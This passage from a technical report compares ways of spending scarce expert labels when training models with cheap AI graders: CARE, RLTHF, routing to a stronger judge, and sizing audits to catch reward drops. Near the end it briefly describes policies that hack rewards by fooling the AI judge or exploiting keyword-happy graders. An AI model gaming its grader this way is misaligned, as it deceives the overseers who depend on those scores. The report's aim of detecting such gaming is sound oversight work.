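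Nobody can calculate this value before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues predict it. Their method, CARE (unrelated to the label model of the same name), uses two small classifiers that look at the model's activations, the lengths of its answers and how much the answers agree. The policy trains on majority labels for the problems where they seem most reliable, which is a quarter of the problems for the larger models. CARE buys labels for the 20% of problems with the highest predicted value among the rest, and drops everything else. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3:

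| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true, chosen by actual value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true, CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| 100% true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems didn't help, because the wrong majority answers to the other problems still ruined training. Choosing problems by actual value, which requires knowing all the true answers in advance, gained about three points for the larger models. CARE did better than that with only a prediction of that value, so its advantage can't come entirely from better choices. Much of the advantage probably comes from dropping more than half of the problems. The random and value-based methods both improved when Wang and colleagues removed the majority labels and trained on only the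 true labels.

Targeting made some difference, since choosing at random among the doubtful problems lowered CARE's scores. But a simpler method, labeling the problems where the model's answers were most scattered, scored 31.5% for the 4B model and 36.9% for the 8B model, similar to random choice. Wang and colleagues also judge each run by its best checkpoint, and finding that checkpoint would take trusted labels beyond the 20%.

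*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human labels on selected preference pairs. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. People then relabel pairs where the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred response only slightly higher than the other response, or lower. On HH-RLHF, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. The reported gain per human label was 15.9 times the gain from labelling randomly chosen pairs.

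That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of pairs. RLTHF also repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out many doubtful AI labels, while the random baseline just mixes human labels with AI ones. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and filtering, the same number of targeted labels raised it only to 75.8%. The paper did not test random labels with the same repetition and filtering, which would have shown what targeting adds.

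The "human" labels in these experiments are also partly model-generated. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels in HH-RLHF, flipped the 25% it disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth. Labels that already agree with one reward model are probably easier for another to learn.

A developer can also send the pairs on which a reward model is most uncertain to a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) paired a small, fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before it decides. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a reward model, the small model was right 68.0% of the time and R1 88.1%. Sending R1 the most uncertain 27% of pairs raised accuracy to 76.6%, compared with 73.5% for a random 27%.

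Uncertain pairs also take longer to judge, and a count of labels doesn't include that time. On another benchmark, RewardBench, R1 took as long to judge the most uncertain 24% of pairs as a random 42%. Targeting uncertain pairs still scored higher, 90.6% against 89.1%, but this 1.5-point lead was smaller than the 2.4-point lead at equal numbers of calls. The lead would probably shrink in the same way if the labels came from an expert who charges by the hour.

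The benefit for a trained policy was less certain. With about 18% of pairs sent to R1, the policy won 29.8% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, compared with 28.5% for random routing and 28.1% for no routing. Randomly routing 6% of pairs gave 26.5%, which is worse than no routing, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

The value of labeling an uncertain pair also depends on why it is uncertain. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports its best results on small budgets from matching answers with similar records, as Swiss chess tournaments do with players. If one answer has a 95% chance of winning, the result conveys only 0.29 bits on average, while an even match conveys up to 1 bit. But a match can also be even because people disagree about the two answers, and then another label reveals little. The R1 router tries to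 avoid such pairs by measuring how far a pair is from the reward model's training data and ignoring how evenly matched the two answers are.

### Why selection made no difference to Ye and Benton

Ye and Benton also tried targeting and found no benefit. They compared choosing answers at random with choosing those on which the cheap grader's repeated scores varied most, and with choosing those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. None of these methods made the updated grader agree better with the expert. Agreement differed more between two prompts written from the same answers than between the averages for the different methods.

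The most likely explanation is that Ye and Benton used their labels differently. In RLAVR, a true answer replaces the reward for one problem, so once the worst mistake is found, the true answer corrects it. Ye and Benton's five to ten examples had to convey a general standard through a prompt, and the wording of the prompt evidently mattered more than the examples behind it. A rubric also has no equivalent of dropping doubtful labels or repeating trusted ones, which produced much of the gain elsewhere.

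Their test was also weak. They chose from only about 100 answers, and some of the largest disagreements were probably noise in the expert's grades. They did not try targeting for fine-tuned graders, which are trained on thousands of critiques and might benefit more.

A more serious weakness for safety is that targeting can miss the grader's confident mistakes. A grader that confidently approves every answer with a keyword won't mark those answers as doubtful, so the expert may never see them. A developer should therefore send the expert some randomly chosen answers. The labels on those answers can also serve as an audit without the reweighting that targeted samples need.

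### Dividing 1,000 labels

Suppose an expert can grade 1,000 answers during a training run, and the developer wants to detect a 5-point fall in true reward between two checkpoints. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the fall has to be about 2.5 standard errors. If each checkpoint has its own sample of *n* grades with standard deviation σ,

n = 2.5² × 2σ² / fall²

A yes/no grade has a standard deviation of up to 50 points, so each checkpoint needs about 1,240 labels. The audit alone would cost more than twice the whole budget. Scores out of 100 carry more detail, and grading both checkpoints on the same prompts cancels out differences in difficulty:

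| Type of grade | Labels per checkpoint | Labels for two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, different prompts | 1,240 | 2,480 |
| Yes/no, same prompts, verdict changes on 20% | 490 | 980 |
| Score, standard deviation of 15, different prompts | 110 | 220 |
| Score, same prompts, changes have a standard deviation of 10 | 25 | 50 |

Ye and Benton's checks of 100 answers would be about the right size to detect a 5-point fall if the scores were like those in the third row. With yes/no grades, that many answers per checkpoint would reliably detect only falls of about 18 points or more.

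If the expert gives scores with a standard deviation of 15, the developer could divide the budget like this:

| Stage | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | Measure the starting model, then train the grader |
| First refresh | 200 | Check for a fall, then retrain the grader |
| Second refresh | 200 | Check for a fall, then retrain the grader |
| Final audit | 200 | Estimate the final model's quality on new prompts |

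Each of the first 800 labels has two uses. The labels at each refresh should be a random sample of the policy's current answers. A 5-point fall between consecutive stages would trigger an alarm at least 95% of the time. With yes/no grades, the same division of labels would detect such a fall only about a quarter to a third of the time.

The developer can improve those odds by accepting more false alarms. If any fall larger than one standard error triggers a refresh, the developer can use yes/no grades to detect a 5-point fall between the two refreshes about half the time, with a false alarm in roughly one check in six. This looser threshold is probably worthwhile, because a false alarm only brings a refresh forward, while a missed fall may damage the policy. Saving a checkpoint at every stage also lets the developer return to an earlier version of the policy.

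This plan assumes 400 labels are enough to improve the grader. That is plausible for a reward model that already works fairly well, but Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning runs started with 3,000 critiques. A developer in their position with 1,000 labels would probably do better to leave the grader's weights unchanged, test a few prompts and use most of the labels for checks. For research plans, the untuned grader would then close about 39% of the gap at best.

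The average score can also hide a rare exploit. If 1% of the final model's answers contain the exploit, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If the expert finds none, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1.5%, provided the expert would recognize the exploit. Adding the AI judge's grades to the audit helps least when hacking is most severe, because a policy that fools the judge weakens the correlation between the judge's grades and the expert's.

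The final 200 labels are an independent check only if the developer doesn't use them to choose a model. If the score is disappointing and the developer uses those labels to pick an earlier checkpoint, they will need new labels to get an unbiased estimate of that checkpoint's performance.
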